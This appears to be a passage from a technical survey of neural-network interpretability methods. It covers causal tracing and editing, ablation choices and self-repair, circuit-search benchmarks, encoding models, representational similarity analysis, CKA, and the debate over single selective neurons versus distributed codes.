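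Hase and colleagues tested this inference in 2023. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, then the layers with the largest tracing effects should be the best ones to edit. Across many facts and layers, they found almost no relation between tracing effect and editing success. The choice of layer was a strong predictor of whether an edit would work, and adding the tracing effect at that layer improved the prediction by practically nothing. They then tried other editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing effects were related to success for one of these goals, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

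Defenders of localization can reply that tracing and editing serve different purposes. Tracing identifies the activations that carry a fact when the model processes a prompt normally, while editing aims to find weights that can be changed to produce a new output. Since each layer adds to the residual stream and later layers read from it, an edit in one layer may override a fact that the model would have retrieved in another. This reply is sound, and Hase and colleagues accept that understanding how a model works may not reveal the best way to change it. But the reply also implies that successful edits are not good evidence for a fact's claimed location.

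Other researchers reply that the problem is how people localize. Guo and colleagues reported in 2024 that edits to components that look up facts about a subject were more robust to changes in question format than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. They were also harder to undo by retraining the model on the old fact. Localization may therefore still help with editing if it identifies what the components do as well as where the effect is largest.

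### The choice of ablation

Every score for a circuit depends on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one head adds 3 to the lead of "open" over "opens" when the subject is plural and 1 when it is singular, and another part of the network always subtracts 2. The model's overall preference is then +1 for "The keys to the cabinet" and −1 for "The key to the cabinet". A researcher who wants to disable the head on the plural sentence has three common options:

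| Replacement for the head's output | New output | Lead of "open" |
|---|---|---|
| Its average over both sentences | 2 | 0 |
| Its value for the singular sentence | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Replacing the output with its average leaves the model with no preference between the two verb forms, and replacing it with the value from a singular subject makes the model write "opens". Setting the output to zero produces a stronger preference for "opens" than any real singular subject would, because it also removes a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Wang and colleagues gave the same reason for avoiding zeros, which had made their results noisy.

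Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that the faithfulness scores of published circuits are very sensitive to details of method that had looked unimportant, such as whether researchers ablated whole heads or only the connections between them. They concluded that a score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, since the choice of ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform.

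Asiaee found the same dependence outside language models, in a network that recognizes handwritten digits. He reduced one of its layers from 512 units to 256 and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping activations between images. One reduced version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 0.1 probability of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when that probability was 0.5. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement under different conditions, so a researcher who reports only one should state the swap probability.

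### Compensation after ablation

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found were an early example of what researchers later called self-repair. When researchers disable one component, others often make up for part of the loss, so the disabled component seems less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in the larger model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to the rescaling of activations before the output and part to a few neurons, and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

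Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair has a single explanation and that nothing is repaired. They claim that the later components already oppose the earlier one when the model runs normally, and that disabling the earlier component only reduces this opposition. McDougall and colleagues had earlier described an attention head in GPT-2 small that works this way. It suppresses whatever word the model is currently predicting, and suppresses it less when the prediction weakens.

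To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention. They express it as a dose λ, where +1 leaves a component's activation as it is, 0 sets it halfway between its values for two contrasting prompts, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite prompt. In the example of the verb, the average corresponds to λ = 0, the singular value to λ = −1 and zero to λ = −2. So the three usual methods of ablation are different doses of the same treatment. Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later component r contributes

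E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is what r contributes regardless of the dose and γ measures how strongly it depends on the first component. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. In normal operation r contributes −0.5, so it works against the model's answer. At λ = 0 it contributes +0.5, and at λ = −1 it contributes +1.5. A researcher who compared only the normal run with the ablated one would think that r had switched on to help, although it followed the same rule throughout.

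A true backup should stay at its usual level until the loss reaches some threshold, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge whether statements were true or false, and tested 81 neurons and other small components that could respond to the interventions. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative for 52. They fitted each line at three doses and used it to predict the results at two intermediate doses, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. On the IOI task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

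This is good evidence that much of what looked like repair is opposition that was there all along, but weaker evidence that all of it is. Three of the ten IOI heads did not fit this account, and the detailed experiments covered one task at one position in the text. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose effects on words related to truth and falsity were easy to read, and they acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit the intermediate doses as well as a line does. Whether the effect is repair or existing opposition, removing one component at a time is an unreliable way to measure its importance.

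### The cost of searching for circuits

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work, and researchers have since automated the search. One program, ACDC, goes through the connections in a network and discards those whose removal barely affects the output. Such programs take shortcuts because there are too many possible circuits to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone allow 2¹⁴⁴ possible circuits, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

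Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2024 that it is often impossible, in the worst case, to avoid checking every possible circuit. They classified many versions of the question "which parts produce this behavior?" for simple feed-forward networks by how fast the computing time must grow with the size of the network. Many versions are intractable, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that certain well-known hard problems have no fast solution. Several remain intractable even if researchers accept an approximate answer or limit the size of the circuit. Some more modest questions can be solved efficiently.

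A worst-case result means that every efficient method fails on some networks. It doesn't establish whether networks trained on ordinary text are among them, and the programs researchers use may work well on such networks. But without a guarantee, researchers can only tell whether a program has found a good circuit by testing the circuit, and the scores used for testing have the problems described above.

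### Circuit benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Mueller and colleagues complained in 2024 that most interpretability studies used their own evaluations, so nobody could compare methods. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote in *Evaluating Explanations* that the available measures still covered only particular methods or artificial tasks, and cited a case in which two research groups had given incompatible explanations of the same model. That year a group led by Mueller released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which runs different methods on the same models and tasks, including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

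One part of MIB scores methods for finding circuits by measuring faithfulness at many circuit sizes. It separates the goal of finding the parts that help the model give the right answer from the goal of finding all the parts with a strong effect, including those that work against the right answer. A single score can blur this difference. GPT-2 small's negative name movers, for example, belong in the circuit only for the second goal. In the first results, the best methods either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep.

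Asiaee's study from July 2026 adds measures of statistical uncertainty. He tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads by restoring their normal activations during a run on an altered prompt. Every circuit recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name. The three name movers alone recovered 96.4%, probably because their normal output already contains "Mary", so restoring it inserts the answer. The score by itself gives little reason to include the heads that detect the repeated name, although they are essential to Wang and colleagues' explanation of how the model chooses between the names. Asiaee states that his method makes estimates of a chosen score reliable but cannot show that the score measures the right thing.

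IOI remains a common test case, partly because researchers know so much about it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to look for signs of failure in GPT-2 small, which answered correctly 79.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, perhaps because they compared only the two names, while the newer study required the right next word. The circuit's fame is a drawback for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that can recall the circuit may score well without analyzing the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and lists particular heads from the published literature. GPT-5 mistakenly credited the work to Anthropic, though most of its authors were at Redwood Research. It also wrote that the S-inhibition heads lower the logit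 of the repeated name, whereas Wang and colleagues found that these heads redirect the attention of the name movers.

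## Encoding models and representational similarity

Circuit researchers can disable any attention head in a model and run the same sentence again. Neuroscientists can seldom do anything comparable to a living brain, and they can record only part of its activity, so many of them judge an account of a brain area by how well it predicts responses to stimuli that weren't used to build it. Groups that apply this standard to language models want an account of how a model processes "The keys to the cabinet open the door" to predict its activations for other sentences too. They also compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by how far stimuli that produce similar activations in one also produce similar activations in the other.

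The standard suits partly understood systems because researchers can score a theory before anyone knows the mechanism, and can compare rival theories on the same recordings.

### How an encoding model works

An encoding model predicts neural responses or activations from features of the stimulus that the researcher has chosen. For a sentence, these might be the identity of each word and whether the subject and the last noun are singular or plural. They can also be the activations of another network, which has in effect already computed a set of features.

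The model then predicts the response to stimulus s as a weighted sum of its features:

ŷ(s) = Σₖ wₖfₖ(s)

Here fₖ(s) is the value of feature k for that stimulus, and wₖ is the weight the model gives it. The researcher fits the weights to the measured responses y(s) by making this quantity as small as possible:

Σₛ (y(s) − ŷ(s))² + λ Σₖ wₖ²

The second term penalizes large weights, which is called regularization. Without it, a model with many features and few recordings can fit the noise in the recordings almost perfectly. Suppose the only feature is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Two plural sentences produce responses of 3 and 1 relative to the average, and two singular ones produce −1 and −3. With no penalty the best weight is 2, and with λ = 4 it shrinks to 1.

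Next, the researcher uses the fitted weights to predict responses to sentences not used in the fitting, and correlates the predictions with the measurements. The last step corrects for noise, because a brain never responds exactly the same way twice and even a perfect theory would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, from repeated presentations of a stimulus or from how well one individual's responses predict another's. If the model's correlation is 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.50, the model reaches 60% of the ceiling. Researchers who use explained variance square both numbers first and get 0.09 / 0.25, or 36%, for the same model, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable.

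A probe, which neuroscientists call a decoding model, works in the opposite direction and predicts the feature from the activations. Suppose an activation has 100 values with equal variance. One depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural, and the others are unrelated to the subject's number. A probe could recover the subject's number every time, but an encoding model that used only the subject's number would explain 1% of the variance. A researcher could not tell from the probe's accuracy how much else the layer contains.

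Encoding models suit neural networks well because the noise ceiling is 1. The same input always gives the same activations, so any shortfall in prediction means that the features or the form of the encoding model are wrong. But in 2024 *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* described encoding models as "comparatively absent" from interpretability research, and recommended them for measuring how much of a layer's activity the known features leave unexplained.

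### Representational similarity analysis

Nobody knows which unit of a network corresponds to which brain cell, or to which voxel, the small block of tissue that a brain scanner measures. An encoding model handles this by fitting weights. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) set out to avoid the problem in *Representational Similarity Analysis*. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two systems by the distances between stimuli within each, so it needs no matching of units. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens this to comparing the urban layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, cities of vastly different size.

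The researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems, records each system's pattern of activity for each stimulus, and calculates the distance between every pair of patterns within a system, often as 1 minus their correlation. The table shows invented results for the six pairs formed by four phrases, which combine a singular or plural subject with a singular or plural attractor. Rank 1 is the smallest distance. The last two columns show the distances to expect if a system represented only the subject's number or only the attractor's.

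| Pair of phrases | Rank in a brain area | Rank in a network layer | Subject's number only | Last noun's number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key to the cabinet / key to the cabinets | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| keys to the cabinet / keys to the cabinets | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| key to the cabinet / keys to the cabinet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| key to the cabinets / keys to the cabinets | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| key to the cabinet / keys to the cabinets | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
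| key to the cabinets / keys to the cabinet | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The brain and the network differ by one rank on four of the six pairs, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation for n pairs is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24 / 210 ≈ 0.89

Both systems arrange the phrases in nearly the same way. The same calculation can test a theory, since a theory also predicts distances. With tied distances sharing a rank, each system's ranks correlate at 0.83 with the "subject's number only" column and at 0 with the "last noun's number only" column. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe this as finding which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasizes.

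In the best-known use of RSA, Kriegeskorte and other researchers showed people and monkeys the same pictures of animate and inanimate objects while measuring activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a brain area involved in recognizing objects. They scanned the people and recorded from the monkeys with electrodes, so no voxel had a counterpart among the monkeys' cells. *Object representations match closely between man and monkey*, from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, explains how they checked each picture separately, by correlating its distances to the other 91 pictures in one species with those in the other. The 92 pictures give 4,186 distances, so a close match is far less likely to arise by chance than in an example with six.

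RSA can detect only the distinctions that the stimuli contain. The four phrases about keys, for example, could not show whether either system separates metal objects from wooden ones.

### Centered kernel alignment

Machine learning researchers often use a relative of RSA called centered kernel alignment (CKA), from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. In its simplest form, the researcher subtracts the average activation in each network, then measures the similarity of two stimuli i and j by multiplying their activations coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. This gives a table of similarities K for one network and L for the other, and

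CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a network's activations or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change it, but stretching them in only one direction does.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a measure, CKA, that changes when activations are stretched more in some directions than in others. They prove that a measure that ignored every reversible linear change, including this stretching, would give the same score to all layers with at least as many neurons as there are stimuli, provided that the layers' activations vary in as many independent directions as there are stimuli. Encoding models avoid this problem by testing predictions on new stimuli. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the directions in which activations vary most are similar across networks trained from different random starting weights, so a measure that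 ignores stretching discards real information. CKA matched the corresponding layers of such networks, which earlier measures had failed to do. They found that early layers learned similar representations from different datasets and later layers did not.

### Networks as models of the brain

Neuroscientists had turned to artificial networks because hand-built encoding models worked poorly beyond the first stages of vision. Cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges, and a short formula predicts many of their responses fairly well. No comparable formula existed for later areas such as V4 and IT.

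In 2014, Yamins and colleagues took a different approach, which Yamins and DiCarlo later called goal-driven modeling. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, to categorize pictures of objects, and used its activations as the features of an encoding model. Cao and Yamins (2021) review the results in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. The network's top layer best predicted the responses of cells in monkey IT, and an intermediate layer best predicted those in V4, which supplies much of IT's input. The researchers trained the network without brain data and used recordings only to fit the weights between its units and each cell.

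The comparisons with other models make this result convincing. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that corresponded to other brain areas all predicted the cells less well. An "ideal observer" given the correct category of every picture also did worse than the model that computed the category from pixels, so category information alone was not enough to predict IT.

Brain-Score soon turned the approach into a competition, with a leaderboard that ranks models on benchmarks built from data such as neural recordings. The Transmitter's *Trading places* presents it as an example of neuroscience becoming a predictive discipline. In 2021 Schrimpf, who led its development, and his colleagues extended the method to language by comparing 43 language models with scans and electrode recordings from people reading or listening. The best transformers, of the generation of GPT-2, predicted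 nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences, though their scores were lower for people listening to stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better, but skill at other language tasks showed no such relation.

These percentages are relative to the noise ceiling. Brain recordings of responses to language are noisy, so a model can approach the ceiling and still leave most of the measured variation unexplained. Untrained networks also did surprisingly well in this study, so some of the match comes from the design of transformers rather than what they learn about language.

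### Predicting activations from a description

The same standard can be applied to a network's own units, with an English sentence replacing the list of features. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this for GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 pieces of text marked with one neuron's activation on each token and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. Then GPT-4, given only the description, predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other texts. They based the description's score on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

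To see how the score works, suppose a unit's activations on the eight words of "The keys to the cabinet open the door" are 9 for "keys", 3 for "cabinet", 3 for "door" and 0 elsewhere. Under the description "plural nouns", the predicted activations are 10 for "keys" and 0 elsewhere, which have a correlation of 0.90 with the real ones. Under "household objects", they are 10 for all three nouns and 0 elsewhere, and the correlation is 0.81. This sentence hardly separates the two descriptions. Sentences about senators, who are plural but not household objects, and about a single lamp would separate them better, so the choice of test texts matters a great deal.

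Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 neurons in the network, and just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8. A low score may mean that the description is poor, that GPT-4 applied a good description badly, or that the neuron responds to a mixture of things that no short sentence covers. Researchers have since used the same kind of score for the features that sparse autoencoders find. In both cases, the score measures how well people or models can predict a unit's activity, not what the unit contributes to the output.

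### The case for prediction as explanation

Critics of goal-driven models call them curve fitting because a researcher has to fit weights before a network can predict any cell's response. Cao, a philosopher, and Yamins accept that an explanation should describe a mechanism, with parts of the model corresponding to parts of the brain. They argue that a network can meet this standard if it satisfies two further conditions.

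The model must run on the same kind of input that the animal receives, such as a new picture, and produce the behavior that the researcher wants to explain. A diagram of boxes and arrows between brain areas cannot do this, so nobody can find out whether it omits something essential.

The model must also correspond to a brain in the way that one animal's brain corresponds to another's. No two monkeys have matching cells in IT, yet neuroscientists treat them as having the same visual system. Researchers usually predict the response of each cell in one monkey from a weighted sum of the responses of cells in the same area of another. Cao and Yamins argue that researchers who accept this method between two monkeys can't dismiss it as curve fitting between a monkey and a network. The comparison between monkeys also supplies a noise ceiling, because it is unreasonable to expect a model to predict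 a monkey's responses better than another monkey's responses do.

These conditions exclude some very accurate predictors. One research group trained a seven-layer network that reproduced the output of a detailed simulation of a single brain cell. None of the network's layers or units corresponds to a part of the cell, so Cao and Yamins do not count it as a description of the cell's mechanism. They also admit that weighted sums may be too permissive. Some parts of IT contain many cells that respond to faces, and a weighted sum can make such cells rarer or more common than they are in any animal.

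In a companion paper, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that success at a difficult prediction is evidence about mechanism. They compare the network's success to that of Watson and Crick's model of DNA, which accounted for a pattern of spots on X-ray photographs that a very different structure would have been unlikely to produce. Most possible predictions of how IT cells respond to new pictures would be wrong, so if a network trained only to name objects predicts the responses correctly, they think some deep similarity between the network and the brain is a better explanation than coincidence.

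To explain the similarity, Cao and Yamins propose the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it. Many different networks can tell a circle from a square on a gray background. Far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories, so a network and a brain that both recognize objects in natural scenes are more likely to work alike. The remaining solutions could still vary, and Cao and Yamins concede that nothing guarantees a unique one. Evolution also worked under limits that no network faces, such as the supply of energy.

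The principle conflicts with how linguists study grammar. Choosing "open" over "opens" in sentences from a simple template is easy, and a network could succeed by making the verb agree with the first noun. Cao and Yamins recommend starting with difficult, realistic tasks instead of thoroughly studying a simplified one, even though this makes experiments harder to control. Linguists build minimal pairs to isolate one ability from everything else. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* places Cao and Yamins among several defenders of deep neural networks as models of vision, who can accept that the explanations are incomplete, while others doubt that successful prediction reveals a mechanism at all.

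### Adding interventions and levels of analysis

Requiring a prediction to hold after an intervention can bring prediction closer to causal inference. The Transmitter illustrates this with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches. An algorithm might learn to use headaches to predict symptom relief. If patients then take Tylenol, the headaches stop but the relief continues, so the prediction fails. A prediction based on dopamine would still hold.

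A researcher could study subject-verb agreement in the same way. Suppose an encoding model predicts the activations in a late layer of a language model from the subject's number, and fits well on ordinary sentences. The researcher could use an interchange intervention to make the subject's number singular in an earlier layer. If the encoding model is right about the dependence, the late layer should change as the encoding model predicts. The Transmitter adds that correctly predicting the effects of interventions does not by itself identify a mechanism, because researchers still have to measure and manipulate the component processes.

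*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* describes how Tucker and colleagues successfully combined reading a model's activations with intervening on them. After "I saw the boy and the girl", the next word could be "was" or "were", depending on whether the girl alone or both children are the subject. Tucker and colleagues recovered a model's analysis of the sentence from its activations, then altered that analysis, which changed the word the model predicted. According to the paper, the geometry of activations cannot support a causal claim without an intervention, and is better used to suggest and test hypotheses.

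In 2024, Vilas and colleagues proposed organizing such combinations by Marr's levels. *Multilevel Interpretability* independently proposed the same that year and recommends that each study state the level of its main claim.

Vilas and colleagues describe "mutual constraints" between levels, meaning that findings at one level limit what can be true at another. If behavioral tests show that a model often agrees with an attractor, an algorithm that always finds the subject cannot be a complete account of the model's behavior. The hardware also limits which algorithms are possible. In a model like GPT-2, each position receives information only from earlier ones, so the model cannot use an algorithm that reads the rest of the sentence before choosing a verb.

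The multilevel group recommends characterizing behavior before searching for circuits, and quotes the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's remark that a wing would mystify someone who did not know that birds fly. Other neuroscientists dispute this order. György Buzsáki argues that starting from psychological terms such as "memory" ties research to everyday ideas about the mind. He thinks researchers should first document what neurons do, then ask what functions they could carry out.

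## Single neurons and distributed codes as units of explanation

Encoding models can predict the activity of a single cell or a whole brain area, and neuroscientists have long disagreed about which an explanation should describe. Neural network researchers inherited this disagreement. Some want an explanation of how a network processes "The keys to the cabinet open the door" to identify the neuron that represents the subject's plural number. Others expect a pattern of activity across many neurons to represent it, with no single neuron meaning "plural" by itself.

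### The neuron doctrine and distributed representation

The best-known statement of the first view is a 1972 article by the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, which proposed a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception. Barlow argued that a perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the brain's many cells, each of which signals something about as specific as what a word names. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, compares Barlow's "cardinal cells" with the better-known "grandmother cell", an imagined neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. He also discusses concept cells, real neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. These cells respond very selectively to one thing, whatever form it appears in.

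The doctrine suits experimenters because they can record from one cell, find out what it responds to, then silence it and see what changes. Even critics such as Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, describe measuring single neurons as the standard first step in understanding a nervous system and note that it has led to several Nobel Prizes.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) sets out the alternative to local representation, in which each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. One advantage is that the network generalizes automatically. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, learning that chimpanzees like onions also changes some of the connections the network uses for gorillas, so it becomes more likely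 to treat gorillas as liking onions. A network with one unit per animal would need an extra mechanism to do this.

Another advantage is precision. Suppose that n units, each either on or off, have to encode a position in a space with k dimensions, and that each unit switches on for positions within a distance r of its own center. The code changes whenever the position crosses the edge of a unit's zone, so precision a depends on how many zones a line through the space crosses:

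a ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

Enlarging the zone each unit responds to makes the unit less precise but the combination of active units more precise. In six dimensions, doubling the zones' radius multiplies the precision by 2⁵, or 32. The method works only when few positions need encoding at once, because with many positions, different combinations of them activate the same units.

Hinton and colleagues expected some localization, with separate groups of units handling very different kinds of things, such as mental images and sentence structures, and a distributed code within each group. So when circuit researchers show that a particular attention head carries the subject's grammatical number, they have not settled how the head's output encodes it.

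Two invented neurons illustrate what a study of single neurons can miss. Neuron B's activation is c, a whole number from 1 to 101 that is unrelated to grammar, with every value equally likely. Neuron A's activation is c + 1 if the subject is plural and c − 1 if it is singular. Subtracting B from A gives +1 for every plural subject and −1 for every singular one, so a linear probe on the pair is always right. B alone contains no information about the subject. If A is 57, either c is 56 and the subject is plural, or c is 58 and the subject is singular, and the two are equally likely. Only the four values at the ends of A's range determine whether the subject is singular or plural, so the best guess from A alone is right 51% of the time.

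A property can also be undetectable from any single neuron. Suppose that plural subjects always give two neurons the same value, either 1 and 1 or −1 and −1, while singular subjects give them opposite values. If all four cases are equally common, each neuron is positive for half of the plural subjects and half of the singular ones. The two values together still determine whether the subject is singular or plural, but a linear probe could not read this from them, so a probe with a hidden layer would be needed.

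### Evidence for meaningful neurons

Trained networks contain neurons that look like Barlow's. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network only to predict the text of product reviews, and found one unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos call this a particularly recognized example of a selective neuron, but report that when Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit in 2019, the effect on performance was equivocal. A neuron can therefore be a good indicator of a property without being the only place the network stores it.

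Bau and colleagues automated the search for such neurons in image networks in 2017, with a method called network dissection. They used pictures in which people had marked the regions showing various visual concepts, 1,198 in all according to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). For each unit and concept, the method computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. If a unit is active over 50 pixels, a lamp covers 60, and 40 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 40/70, or 0.57. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label. Bau and colleagues also found that individual units matched concepts better than random directions in activation space. This is the most useful result for the neuron doctrine,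 because a random direction should have done about as well if content lay in patterns of activity regardless of individual neurons.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Gulordava and colleagues' recurrent language model, which has 1,300 units in two layers. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how often the network still preferred the right verb. Removing unit 776 sharply lowered accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. The table gives accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy", and a dash means that removing the unit lowered accuracy by less than 10 points.

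| Subject and intervening noun | Whole network (%) | Without unit 776 (%) | Without unit 988 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, singular (boys, car) | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Plural, plural (boys, cars) | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Singular, plural (boy, cars) | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| Singular, singular (boy, car) | 99.2 | – | – |

"The keys to the cabinet" belongs in the first row. If one particular unit out of the network's 1,300 were removed, its accuracy in choosing between "open" and "opens" in such sentences would fall to about chance.

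Lakretz and colleagues also explained how these units store the number. A unit in this type of network, called an LSTM (long short-term memory), has a memory cell C, which it updates at each word:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜC̃ₜ

Here C̃ₜ is a candidate value computed from the current word, the input gate iₜ sets how much of it to write, and the forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep. Both gates take values between 0 and 1. At "keys", the plural unit clears its old memory and writes a value for "plural", say −1. At the singular noun "cabinet", f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, so the new memory is approximately 1 × (−1) + 0 × C̃, which is still −1. Another gate releases the stored value when the network is about to predict the verb.

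The gates need a signal that marks where the phrase ends. Lakretz and colleagues found one unit, 1150, whose activity stayed high from the subject to the verb and then dropped sharply. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that the unit tracked the main subject-verb link consistently across different constructions. Its connections to the two number units were exceptionally strong and had the right signs to hold those units' forget gates open and their input gates shut.

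The same network also had a distributed code. Removing any one unit did no harm when the subject was next to the verb, so Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to read the subject's number from all the other units. The model could do so for several words after the subject, but its predictions reversed when a second noun of the opposite number arrived, because these units encoded the number of the most recent noun. They identified ten such short-range units, and removing them together hurt performance on sentences with the subject next to the verb more than removing random sets of ten. The two long-range units nearly always held the right number even when the network got the verb wrong, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units caused these errors. An account of only the two long-range units would explain how the network can get the verb right but omit a likely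 reason for its errors.

### Removing selective units

The sentiment neuron and the number units were exceptional finds, and researchers also asked whether units with clear meanings generally matter more than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this with image classifiers. They borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

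selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. Neuron A in the invented pair averages 52 for plural subjects and 50 for singular ones, so it scores about 0.02, even though the pair identifies the subject's number perfectly.

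Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity for a class and the damage from removing it was 0.095, near zero. In a larger network for color photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly in the early layers. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes the important units as equally likely to have ambiguous or clear responses. Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had to memorize random labels were more sensitive to the removal of units than networks trained on correct ones. They concluded that analyzing highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity only for whole classes and that features such as edges or textures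 might behave differently.

Zhou and colleagues replied that average accuracy over all classes was the wrong measure of damage. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06, which is why nobody had noticed the damage. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class.

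Zhou and colleagues had only 200 test images per class, so the largest loss among 365 classes will look big partly by chance. Their best defense is a control in which they rotated the activations at random and then removed single directions, which did less damage to individual classes than removing real units did. So the units were special, as Bau and colleagues had found, and the two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's effect on overall accuracy. Lakretz and colleagues ran into a similar problem with averages. Removing the singular unit made little difference on the mixed Wikipedia sentences from the 2016 agreement study, and its role became clear only with sentences built to test it.

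Leavitt and Morcos thought that removal could not settle the matter in either direction. Copies of the same information in other neurons can hide how much it matters, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. And a network that came to rely on selective units during training will suffer without them, even if it could have learned to do the task another way. So they changed the training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

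loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selective units and a positive α rewards them. With a moderate penalty, a network trained on small photographs became less selective (0.22 on average instead of 0.35) and more accurate (53.6% instead of 51.6%). When selectivity was cut to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. In another network, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 with a 2% loss in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the smallest positive α they tried.

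The networks might have spread their selectivity over several neurons, as in the pair A and B, instead of losing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. This combination also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the training had suppressed selectivity in most layers, though not in the last two. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they suggest that the selectivity of single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function.

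Leavitt and Morcos's experiment is better than removing units for finding out whether networks need selective units. It is less relevant to a particular trained network, which may depend on selective units that a differently trained one would do without. Lakretz and colleagues' network needs unit 776 for sentences like the example, even if other networks need no such unit. Leavitt and Morcos also tested only image classifiers, and the studies they cite on neurons in language networks disagree about how much selective neurons matter.

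### Neurons with several meanings

The argument moved on partly because researchers found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Saphra and Wiegreffe call polysemanticity a core problem for analyzing single neurons, and add that the concepts can combine nonlinearly, which makes them hard to separate.

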